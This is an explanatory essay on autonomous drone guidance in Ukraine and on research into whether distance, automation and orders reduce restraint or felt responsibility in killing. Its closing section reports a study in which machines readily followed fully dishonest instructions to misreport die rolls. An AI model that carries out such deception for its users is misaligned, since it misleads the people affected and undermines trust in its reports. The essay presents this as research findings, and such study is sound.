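Jamming has made Ukraine the main testing ground for drones that can finish an attack without an operator. Much of the public evidence comes from people who sell the technology, raise money for it or run the war, and they usually report better performance than outsiders do.

The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* describes an early example. Serhii Sternenko, who raises money for Ukrainian drones, announced that the drones could now hit targets "almost independently". He also said the technology needed improvement and asked for donations to buy more than 1,300 drones. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up said that its GOGOL-M "mother drone" had flown its first autonomous missions and could deliver two smaller attack drones at a range of 300 kilometres. Stepanenko judged that the mother drone's real effectiveness and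 autonomy were unclear.

Ukraine's defence ministry has since said that existing technology automates up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*. The operator designates the target and the system does the rest. The percentage is a poor guide to who makes the decision, because the choice of target falls within the remaining 5%. The targets are also drones with nobody aboard, so the figure does not apply to attacks on vehicles or people.

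The independent assessments from 2025 were much more cautious. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI helped with tracking and with navigation over the last stretch, but that systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw". He said it worked reasonably well on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but that small quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. This admission deserves more weight than most manufacturers' claims, because manufacturers have an incentive to praise their products.

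Some evidence from the front also suggests that the technology can work. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which keeps its lock and continues after losing its signal. No manufacturer selected the recording, but it shows only one flight. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said that without the extra guidance there would have been "absolutely no way" to reach it.

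By 2026 the simpler form of the technology seems to have become common. The Kyiv Independent calls it "fairly standard issue" on small attack drones, but describes the machine-vision software behind it as still fairly simple. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in August that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock" for the last seconds of flight. One of his examples was the Hornet, a longer-range drone that can lose its Starlink satellite connection when it dives steeply. Former Google head Eric Schmidt founded its maker, Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Zhluktenko said that people were still substantially involved in every system now in the field, particularly in choosing the target.

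Another account of the Hornet is hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's, in which a person picks a vehicle and the drone finishes the attack. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, told the BBC in May that Ukraine could launch hundreds of these munitions towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them on to Russian military targets "as they find them". In Brown's account, a person may pick only an area, which would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

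Both could be right if the Hornet has more than one mode, or if the software finds a vehicle and a person then confirms it over the satellite link. Zhluktenko is closer to the units that fly such drones, but his army benefits from saying that its people stay in control. Brown is independent, but he was describing the system from outside. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives Brown some support, saying that AI appears to help select targets in almost every video Ukrainian units release of long-range strikes on Russian supplies, but video of a strike rarely shows whether someone pressed a button first. The same article includes a warning that an error while a drone flies 200 kilometres by itself could make it a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

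Russia may already be using drones that attack without human approval, a step Zhluktenko says Ukraine has not taken. In May 2025 a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six, selected their own targets and needed nobody to authorise the strike. Stepanenko repeats the claim, including an estimate of 30 to 50 launches a day, but qualifies it with "reportedly". The claim comes from the opposing side, and examining captured hardware reveals a drone's capabilities more easily than how its operators use it.

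### The argument for letting the machine finish

Pilots near the front often lack a clear picture, a steady hand and time to think, yet much of the criticism of automated guidance compares it with a pilot who has all three. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that operators in one Ukrainian brigade often spot targets only once they are within reach, and that enemy drones constantly threaten crews as they move into position. A frightened pilot whose video is breaking up may hit the house next to the lorry, and a drone that loses its pilot still comes down somewhere with its explosives. If the pilot chose the right lorry, software that keeps the drone on it carries out the pilot's intention better than the pilot could by hand.

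This argument is strong when the identification is sound and little can change in the final seconds. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* calls for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does, and a reliable lock can strengthen that connection. But automated guidance also carries out attacks that a pilot would have called off at the last moment. Whether it helps or harms civilians overall depends on how many attacks would otherwise have gone astray because of jamming, compared with how many a pilot with a working link would have aborted. Mex describes a hit, and neither he nor Zhluktenko gives a figure for either.

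Precise guidance also doesn't correct a person's choice of the wrong target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No targeting software was involved, and a weapon that aimed itself perfectly at the location he had approved would have made the result worse.

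Ramos thinks AI might have helped him before he gave the order, by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still opposes letting a machine give the order in close ground combat, where he thinks judging what people intend matters more than processing data. His experience supports the first view better than the second, since the judgement that failed that day was human. But it also shows why a tracker can't correct such a mistake, because tracking begins only after a person or other software has decided what to follow.

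## Does distance make people readier to kill?

Many writers on war hold that people kill more easily the further they are from their victims. If they are right, operating a weapon from another continent affects an operator's willingness to attack as well as what the operator knows. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's version of this claim, that it is difficult to harm a person we touch but "quite easy to be cruel" to someone we neither see nor hear. Bauman's version is about what people perceive, while others are about physical distance, and the evidence for the two differs.

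### Grossman, Marshall and Alston

The best-known argument that distance makes killing easier is in *On Killing* (1995) by Dave Grossman, a retired U.S. Army officer who taught psychology at West Point. He argued that most people strongly resist killing other humans, but less so as distance increases. He ranked ways of killing by range, from bare hands and knives, through rifles and grenades, to artillery and bombing. He reported finding nobody who had refused to kill at the longest ranges, and nobody who had suffered psychiatric harm from killing at those ranges. He also described a "mechanical distance" created by seeing the victim through a screen or a thermal sight, so in his account a soldier could be emotionally remote from someone fairly close.

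Grossman relied heavily on the U.S. Army historian S. L. A. Marshall for evidence of this resistance. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall wrote that no more than 15 to 25% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a given action, which he said he had learned by interviewing infantry companies soon after they fought. The historian Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), found no statistics behind the figure. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculation, and an officer who had accompanied him did not recall him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the same war and found little sign that their men commonly failed to shoot.

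Some soldiers surely did hold their fire. But without Marshall's percentages, nobody knows how strong the resistance was, so nobody can work out how much of it distance removes. Comparing riflemen with gunners wouldn't isolate the effect of distance anyway. A rifleman who doesn't shoot may be taking cover from enemy fire, while an artillery crew is usually safer and works as a team supervised by an officer.

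Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, applied the idea to drones in *Study on targeted killings* (2010). He gave two warnings that later writers often treat as one. In the better-known warning, he saw a risk that crews would develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing because they work thousands of miles from the battlefield, through screens and audio. He also warned that commanders and policy makers may be tempted to stretch the rules on whom they can kill, because drones let a state attack without risking its own forces. This temptation could arise even if distance didn't make crews readier to kill.

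Alston cited no research on crews for his first warning, and he proposed better training as the remedy. His strongest evidence came from a visit to Afghanistan, where he found that troops on the ground often misunderstood local practices or believed bad information. He expected a distant drone team to be at an even greater disadvantage, but this argument concerns what the team knows rather than how callous it is.

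Hartmann, who studies violent video games, rejects another assumption behind the comparison with a games console, that players feel nothing for the figures they shoot because they know the game is not real. In his model, players automatically tend to feel present in the game and may respond to its characters as if they had minds, so their enjoyment of virtual violence needs another explanation.

### Milgram's experiments

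The most cited experimental evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, who ran his studies of obedience at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Volunteers believed they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram varied how close the learner was to the volunteer across four versions, with 40 volunteers in each, and counted how many went to 450 volts.

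| What the volunteer perceived | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then went silent | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, whose protests came through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Learner in the same room, whose hand the volunteer had to hold on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

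The four versions differ by only a few metres, so range in the military sense cannot explain the drop. Extra information about the learner did not always contribute to it either, since hearing his protests made almost no difference. The largest drop came when the learner was in the same room. The volunteer could then see him, but he could also see the volunteer, and people may find it harder to hurt someone who is looking at them.

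Distance from the person giving orders, by contrast, reduced obedience. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end. A drone crew is far from its target but in constant contact with its superiors, and going by Milgram's results, both conditions would make it more likely to obey.

Later researchers have found serious faults in the method. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013), Gina Perry used the original recordings to show that the experimenter often departed from his script to press reluctant volunteers. Perry and colleagues (2020) re-examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real tended to obey less. This is a particular problem for the comparison of distances, because volunteers who couldn't see the learner had more reason to suspect a trick.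 Some of the 65% may have carried on because they thought nobody was being hurt.

Computer simulation avoids that problem because everyone knows the victim is not real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Mel Slater and colleagues had 34 people give shocks to a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three saw and heard her, and 11 communicated with her only through text. All 11 in the text group gave every shock, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. The difference could easily be chance in groups this small, but those who saw her showed signs of stress, as if the situation were real. This is one of the few experiments to replace a visible victim with something like the output of a targeting display.

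A more realistic scene does not always make people more restrained. Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants were more likely to push him in virtual reality than to approve of pushing him after reading about the same case. A vivid scene also includes the five people in danger, just as a drone's video can make the threat to friendly troops as vivid as the person the crew may fire on.

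### Killing insects by remote control

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested whether people kill insects more readily from a distance. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that they gave each of 317 students ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten, but the machine was fake and no insects died. Some students sat two feet from it, while others operated it from another room and watched and listened over a video link.

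The remote students killed more insects than those in the same room as the machine. The researchers had told half of the remote students that the machine was elsewhere in the building and the other half that it was across the country, thousands of kilometres away, but this made no significant difference to how many insects they killed.

An insect is a poor substitute for a person, but the method has one advantage over Milgram's. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* points out that killing an insect is irreversible, unlike giving a non-lethal shock.

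The same laboratory, again including Rutchick, repeated the experiment with a new group. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 215 students to sit beside the machine or use it over a video link, and excluded ten who saw through the deception. The remote students killed an average of 4.96 insects beyond the required two, compared with 4.37 for those beside the machine. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

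The remote students did feel better about what they had done. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, they averaged 5.06, against 5.91 for those beside the machine (p = 0.003). The 2017 study, by contrast, found a significant difference in killing but not in emotion. Katz and colleagues combined the two data sets and found no statistical conflict between them, which is plausible if both effects are small. They had recruited enough students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Their estimate for killing was 0.18, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to 0.46. Together, the two studies suggest that remoteness has at most a modest effect on killing.

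Katz and colleagues also report an indirect route, in which remoteness reduced bad feelings and students with fewer bad feelings killed more. But the students rated their emotions after they finished. A student who had just killed eight insects had a reason to decide that it hadn't been upsetting, so the killing may have influenced the ratings as much as the other way round.

Realistic experiments with drones are much rarer. *Stress among UAV operators*, written when the press was first taking up the subject, reports that a search of a psychology database found only one published experiment on stress and drone pilots. Its participants flew a simulated mission that ended in enemy deaths, and the researchers measured their stress. Such an experiment shows how people react to having killed, but it doesn't test whether they would have been less willing to kill from a cockpit.

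### Two explanations

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed that people normally hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch off this self-censure. He called this moral disengagement. People can justify the act by a higher purpose, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to their superiors or spread it across a group, which is also part of Cummings's idea of a moral buffer. They can ignore or play down the harm, and they can regard the victims as less than human or as having brought it on themselves.

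In this theory, distance matters mainly because it hides the harm and makes it easier to overlook the victim's humanity. It predicts that a crew who see a victim's face, family and injuries will hold back more than a crew who do not, whatever the range. It also predicts that people can disengage morally even at arm's length if their leaders give them suitable words and orders, and the history of massacres suggests they can.

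How much dehumanisation matters seems to depend on why people support the killing. In attitude surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more likely to support drone strikes that kill civilians. This did not predict support for strikes that kill terrorists, presumably because people who approve of them believe the victims deserve it. An officer who is sure that a target is a bomb-maker may not need to dehumanise him.

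Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory holds that people think more abstractly about anything distant from them, whether in space, in time or socially. A pilot thinking concretely about a strike might picture the missile hitting a man beside a lorry, while one thinking abstractly might describe it as protecting a convoy. Katz and colleagues note that the broad purposes of killing, such as self-defence, often sound good, while the details rarely do.

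One experiment shows how distance can change a moral judgement. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants rated the responsibility of an actor called Alex, who was either near to them or far away. When he was far away, the average rating was 5.70 if he had intended the eventual outcome and 3.87 if he had not. When he was near, the ratings were 5.02 and 4.19. The two groups were about equally harsh overall, but the distant group gave much more weight to whether he had intended the outcome.

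The theory does not clearly predict more killing. "Protect the convoy" and "never attack civilians" are both abstract ideas, and distance could strengthen either. Katz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more willing to kill one person to save many when they thought about a decision in the distant future. They also cite experiments in which people judged wrongdoing more harshly from a detached point of view. Which principle a remote operator applies may depend on what the briefing and the screen emphasise.

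The two theories make different predictions about a drone crew with an excellent camera. If moral disengagement is the main mechanism, clear video should restore much of the restraint. If construal level is the main mechanism, just knowing that the target is on another continent should make the crew think more abstractly, however clear the video is. The insect experiments count somewhat against the second prediction. In 2017 the stated distance made no significant difference. In 2026 the remote students felt further away from the insects and the machine than the other students did, but they did not report focusing more on the "big picture". The "big picture" result is weak evidence because it rests on a single question.

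### What drone crews report

Drone crews provide the main real-world test, because they combine extreme range with detailed video. In an interview from The New York Times, which Kelly reposted in *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Jean Otto, an epidemiologist who studied the crews' medical records, said that drone pilots may stare at the same piece of ground for days and then "witness the carnage", while pilots of crewed aircraft leave as soon as they can.

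Otto expected to find more mental illness among drone pilots. According to Psychiatric News (2013), she and Bryant Webber compared the records of all 709 U.S. Air Force drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They looked at 12 outcomes, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety. Time reported that the drone pilots' unadjusted rate of mental-health problems was 60% higher, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems. Both groups had lower unadjusted rates than the Air Force as a whole.

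Medical records contain only what people tell their doctors, and pilots have a strong reason to stay quiet because a diagnosis of mental illness stops them from flying, sometimes for months. Later Air Force records, which run to June 2019, also include drone crews' sensor operators, who control the camera, and mission intelligence coordinators. These crew members had about the same overall rate of mental and behavioural diagnoses as people in other Air Force jobs, but a 32% higher rate of PTSD. Drone pilots' overall rate was less than half that of people in other Air Force jobs. Since pilots and sensor operators watch much the same video, selection and pilots' fear of losing their flying status probably explain part of the gap between them.

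Anonymous surveys avoid some of this. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators online for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014). Forty-seven of them (4.3%) reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. That is far above the rate in the medical records (under 1%), but below the 10 to 18% the researchers cite for troops returning from deployment. Crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were about 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less. Trouble sleeping was the most common symptom, and the researchers suspected that rotating shifts caused much of it.

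Only 49% of those invited took part, and people with symptoms may have been more or less willing to respond than others. More importantly for the question of killing, the survey didn't ask what traumatic events crews had experienced, so the 4.3% figure covers both people who had fired missiles and people who had only watched roads. About a quarter of the sample had also been on combat deployments before joining a drone unit.

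A later survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered 715 American drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. According to Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), 6.15% met the criteria for PTSD. The risk was related to the number of incidents in which bystanders died and to whether the person felt partly responsible for a bystander's death. The researchers used a newer definition of PTSD and included only people who had witnessed a traumatic event, so the higher rate doesn't show that crews had become more distressed since 2014.

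Evidence from other forces is thinner. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, tested 41 Israeli drone operators, 78% of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average depression and anxiety scores were well below the level for a diagnosis. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews and years of contact with them, calls it a myth that distance makes crews indifferent and killing easier. However, French crews work in the region where they fight, and any crew has an interest in rejecting the "Playstation" label.

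Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, state that drone operators suffer PTSD at rates comparable to those of some combat troops. But the only large study for which they give a figure, on U.S. Army operators, found a rate of 8.2% within two years, which they describe as lower than usual for deployed troops. The review is more useful on moral injury, which is lasting guilt, shame or anger after doing or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. PTSD questionnaires focus on symptoms such as flashbacks and jumpiness, so they may miss a person who is calm and sleeps well but believes he has murdered someone.

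Xue and colleagues report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance, though formal PTSD rates may not differ. Both watch people die on screen, so the difference, if it is real, suggests that taking part in a killing causes more guilt and shame than watching one, even from thousands of kilometres away.

### Why distress doesn't settle the question

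The surveys measure how people feel after firing, not how ready they were to fire. Commentators often cite this distress as proof that distance has not made killing easier, but someone can fire without much hesitation and suffer for years because of it, especially if the camera reveals a child's body that was not visible before the strike.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 pilots face the same doubtful target. If they were in cockpits above it, 500 would fire, and 5% of those (25 people) would later have lasting symptoms of distress. If they were in a control room at home, 700 would fire, and 10% of those (70 people) would have lasting symptoms because they watch the aftermath. In this example, distance makes the pilots readier to kill, yet almost three times as many have lasting symptoms, partly because more of them fire.

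Low distress is just as easy to misread, because it might mean that killing has become easy or that crews fire only when they are confident the attack is justified. The insect studies show that killing and emotion don't always change together, even in a simple experiment. One found a clear difference in killing but not in emotion, and the other found the reverse.

To test whether distance lowers resistance to killing, researchers would need to compare how often drone crews and other crews decline to fire when they could, given similar targets and rules. None of the surveys of drone crews recorded refusals. The surveys do refute the crudest version of the "Playstation" claim, that remote killing has no psychological effect on the people who do it. They also count against Grossman, who reported finding no psychiatric harm at the longest ranges, although he was writing about artillery and bomber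 crews, who rarely saw the people they hit.

### Detail, kilometres and symbols

The contrast between bomber crews and drone crews is the main reason to think that the detail an operator sees matters more than physical distance. A bomber crew a few kilometres above a city may see only smoke, while a drone crew on another continent may know when a man takes his children to school. The experiments support half of the hypothesis fairly well, namely that physical distance by itself has little effect. Milgram's results changed sharply over a few metres, and in the 2017 insect study an imagined journey across the United States had no significant effect.

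The evidence that detail matters, rather than distance, is weaker. In both insect studies the remote group had live pictures and sound, so neither tested the effect of removing the picture. In the 2026 study the remote students did not find the task significantly less vivid than the others did, but they still felt less troubled by it. Being in the same room as the victim may have an effect that a good camera can't reproduce. A proper test would vary distance and detail separately. It would give some people video and others a map symbol, tell half of each group that the target is nearby, and keep the orders and the stakes the same.

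Seeing a target in detail can also make a crew more or less willing to kill him. After days of watching, they may see him as a father and neighbour and hesitate, or they may become convinced that he really does plant bombs. Pictures of the aftermath can influence only later strikes.

If detail provides some restraint, replacing video with symbols removes that restraint before and after the attack. An officer who approves an attack on a red icon doesn't see the child beside the lorry, and when the icon vanishes he doesn't see the body. Bandura's theory would predict less hesitation and less distress in such a job, so medical records showing little distress in a targeting cell would be poor evidence that its members were choosing carefully. This is an inference from experiments on shocks and insects, and it matters most when the symbol stands for people.

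In five studies, people tended to assume that unidentified bystanders in a combat zone were enemies, which made them less concerned about killing the bystanders. A display that marks a person only as "unknown" may therefore encourage the user to assume the person is an enemy. But a symbol also omits skin colour, clothing and a frightening face, any of which might lead someone to fire without good reason.

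One possible remedy is a command display that starts with a summary and lets users open further layers as they need them, as McDermott and Folds (2022) propose in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*. An officer could then click on the red icon and watch the video behind it. But McDermott and Folds also describe construal level theory as holding that people prefer more abstract information as psychological distance grows. If so, the officers who feel furthest from the target would be the least likely to click.

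## Does automation weaken the operator's sense of responsibility?

An officer who approves a strike on the advice of software may feel that the software chose the target. If so, automation could weaken an operator's conscience even when the operator sees the victims clearly. Feeling less responsible is different from being less responsible, which depends on what the operator did, knew and could have prevented, and from being blamed less, which depends on other people. Suppose a program mislabels a school bus as a troop carrier, and an officer with ten seconds to decide approves the strike. He may feel little responsibility because he trusted the label, and he may bear little because he couldn't have checked it, yet the press may still put most of the blame on him.

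### The moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings used the term "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguished it from Bandura's moral disengagement, which takes place in a person's mind. The buffer makes this disengagement easier.

Her argument starts with the operator's distance from the target. Operators can launch some missiles from over 1,000 miles away, and a screen adds emotional distance. She relies on Grossman and Milgram for this premise, so its strength depends on their evidence.

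Cummings then argued that people treat computers as agents, especially when a machine has a lot of authority but gives little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their automated flight systems. In interviews, 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. People also tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and she suggested that a computer could act as another member. Finally, once a system has a record of good advice, its users may accept it as a legitimate authority and follow it by default. If all these premises are true, an operator could kill without thinking properly about the consequences.

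One of her examples was a missile that operators can redirect to a new target within minutes. Older missiles took months of planning and could not change course after launch, so their users had more time to deliberate. Another was a military planning tool whose help button was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could make planning lethal strikes feel more like playing a game.

Cummings offered no experiment showing that either design changed how responsible its users felt. In the missile example, being able to redirect the missile also lets the operator steer it away from a bus. Her best experimental evidence came from Linda Skitka and colleagues, who found that people in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their performance. This suggests that accountability makes people more careful, but it doesn't show that automation makes them feel less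 accountable.

Cummings drew on Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who argued in 1992 that only people can be moral agents, because responsibility requires intentions and computers have none. They thought poor design could obscure this by reducing people to mechanical steps in a process whose purpose they lose sight of, or by making the computer seem to have intentions, so that people leave moral decisions to it.

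One of their examples was APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors only to consult it, but overworked doctors who had found it accurate might come to follow it routinely and tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off life support. An article in The Conversation applies the argument to software that recommends targets, and asks whether operators might eventually see people as items on a screen.

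### Measuring the sense of agency

Experiments can test Friedman and Kahn's claim about what users feel, though not their philosophical claim about what computers are. Psychologists do this by studying the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask how much control they felt. But people like to take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones, so many researchers add an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the delay. People tend to give shorter estimates when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moved their finger. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

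Psychologists disagree about what binding measures. Marc Buehner (2012) found that people also underestimated the delay when a machine pressed the key and caused the result. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect when people merely watched a virtual hand press a button. Binding may therefore partly reflect a belief that one event caused another, whoever was responsible.

The two measures can also give different results. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, participants said they felt less control when they obeyed orders, whether the outcome was good or bad, but the outcome affected the indirect measure. Neither measures moral responsibility directly, since a person can feel in full control of a light switch without feeling that anything moral is at stake.

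### Choosing, steering and pressing the button

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simulated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, had to change course whenever another plane appeared in their path. The software detected the other plane in all four versions of the task. In the least automated version, the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. The software took over the first of these steps in the second version, the first two in the third, and all three in the fourth.

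Participants saw a message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked, and estimated how long the message had taken to appear. After every nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step towards full automation, their time estimates grew longer and their ratings fell.

Participants pressed the same button in the first three versions, so the work they did beforehand must have affected how they felt about the result. By analogy, an officer who only presses "approve" may feel less responsible for a strike than one who found and identified the target. But the sample was small, nobody could get hurt, and automation had no significant effect on the time estimates at the shortest delay (750 milliseconds). The participants were also right to give themselves less credit, because they had done less.

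Automation that helps with steering can instead strengthen a person's sense of control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick. Unknown to them, a computer corrected part of their error. People felt more in control with some help than with none, and their sense of control began to decline only when the computer corrected more than 90% of the error. With full automation, when the joystick did nothing, they felt less in control than without help.

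The two experiments automated different things. In the flight task, participants could see that the software had taken over their decision, while in the joystick task they kept moving the joystick and hidden help made them look skilful. A drone pilot whose software smooths the steering may therefore feel more responsible for a hit, even though the software did much of the steering. Lock-on is closer to full automation because the pilot stops steering, but the pilot still chose the target, and the joystick experiment didn't involve that choice.

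### Acting under orders

Military operators also work under orders, which can affect their sense of agency even without automation. Emilie Caspar's research group has studied this with real electric shocks. One participant can press a key that gives another a painful shock and earns a small payment, or a key that does neither. In some rounds the participant chooses, and in others an experimenter tells them which key to press. In an early experiment, participants estimated the delay after their key press at 367 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 426 when they were under orders. The researchers took the longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

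In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's military academy and 39 civilian students. Orders weakened binding in the civilians but had no significant effect on it in the cadets. A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. Orders weakened binding in the senior cadets but not in the junior cadets or the privates.

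The researchers concluded that junior cadets and privates had a weak sense of agency even when they were free to choose, and that training officers to answer for their actions might restore it. This is possible, but they compared different people instead of following the same people through training. They also scored each estimate against that participant's own average, which makes overall levels of agency hard to compare between groups. The study therefore gives better evidence of how much orders changed each group's estimates than of whether privates feel less agency than officers.

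Refusing an order is a more direct sign that someone takes responsibility. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. An experimenter ordered them to give shocks but told them in advance that they could refuse. The cadets refused less often than the civilians. When they did refuse, their time estimates implied a weaker sense of agency than the civilians had. A cadet who protects someone by defying an order is hardly avoiding responsibility, so the result is another reason not to treat binding as a measure of conscience.

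In targeting, a machine may carry out the order. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters who carries out an order. Participants lay in a brain scanner and told either a person or a simple robot whether to shock a victim. In other rounds, they only passed on an experimenter's orders to a person.

| Participant's role | Felt responsibility | Shocks in 60 rounds |
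|---|---|---|
| Deciding, with a robot carrying out the order | 82% | 24.1 |
| Deciding, with a person carrying out the order | 81% | 24.3 |
| Passing on an experimenter's order to a person | 56% | 24.6 (of 30 ordered) |

Replacing the person with a robot did not change the number of shocks or, as far as the researchers could tell, how responsible people felt. Their responsibility ratings differed greatly when they were passing on someone else's decision. But a follow-up study that measured binding found no difference between commanders and intermediaries.

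This counts against the idea that having a machine carry out an attack is enough to make a commander feel less responsible. But the robot only did what the participant had just told it to do, as a guided missile would. It didn't make recommendations or choose the victim. An officer who accepts a recommendation from targeting software may be more like the intermediary, since much of the decision came from elsewhere.

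### When the software leaves one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to using the approval screen. They asked 274 people to oversee an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time something went wrong, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed six, but for some participants an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last video every action led to a crash, and afterwards participants rated their moral responsibility.

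Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six options, but *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* reviews earlier work in which people's sense of agency fell more gradually as their options narrowed. Participants with one option didn't shift responsibility to the system's developer, whom they rated about as responsible as the other participants did.

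An officer whose screen shows one recommended target, as in Talbert's triage trap, is in a similar position to the participants. But participants rarely rejected every action, and doing so did nothing to save the drone. Rejecting a strike spares whoever is at the target, so an officer with one recommendation still has a meaningful choice if there is time and evidence to make it. The experiment may understate how much responsibility such an officer would feel.

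Feeling less responsible didn't make people perform worse. In the first nine videos, participants given only one option chose correctly more often because the AI always left the right answer available. If the AI had been wrong, the restriction would have forced them into a mistake or a useless rejection.

Faas and colleagues also warn that designers could add pseudo-choices to make people feel in charge. For example, a targeting program could ask an officer which of two aircraft should carry out a strike after everyone has stopped asking whether the strike should happen. The officer might then feel responsible for a decision he had no real part in.

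### Giving a machine a vague goal

Delegation can also make people willing to have things done that they wouldn't do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest.

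Other participants had a machine report for them. Some gave it explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others chose examples for the machine to learn from, and roughly half stayed honest. A third group only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and just 12 to 16% of them stayed honest.

The dial let people profit from a lie without having to ask for it explicitly. In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They didn't always request more cheating from machines than from people, but the machines were far more likely than people to follow a fully dishonest instruction.

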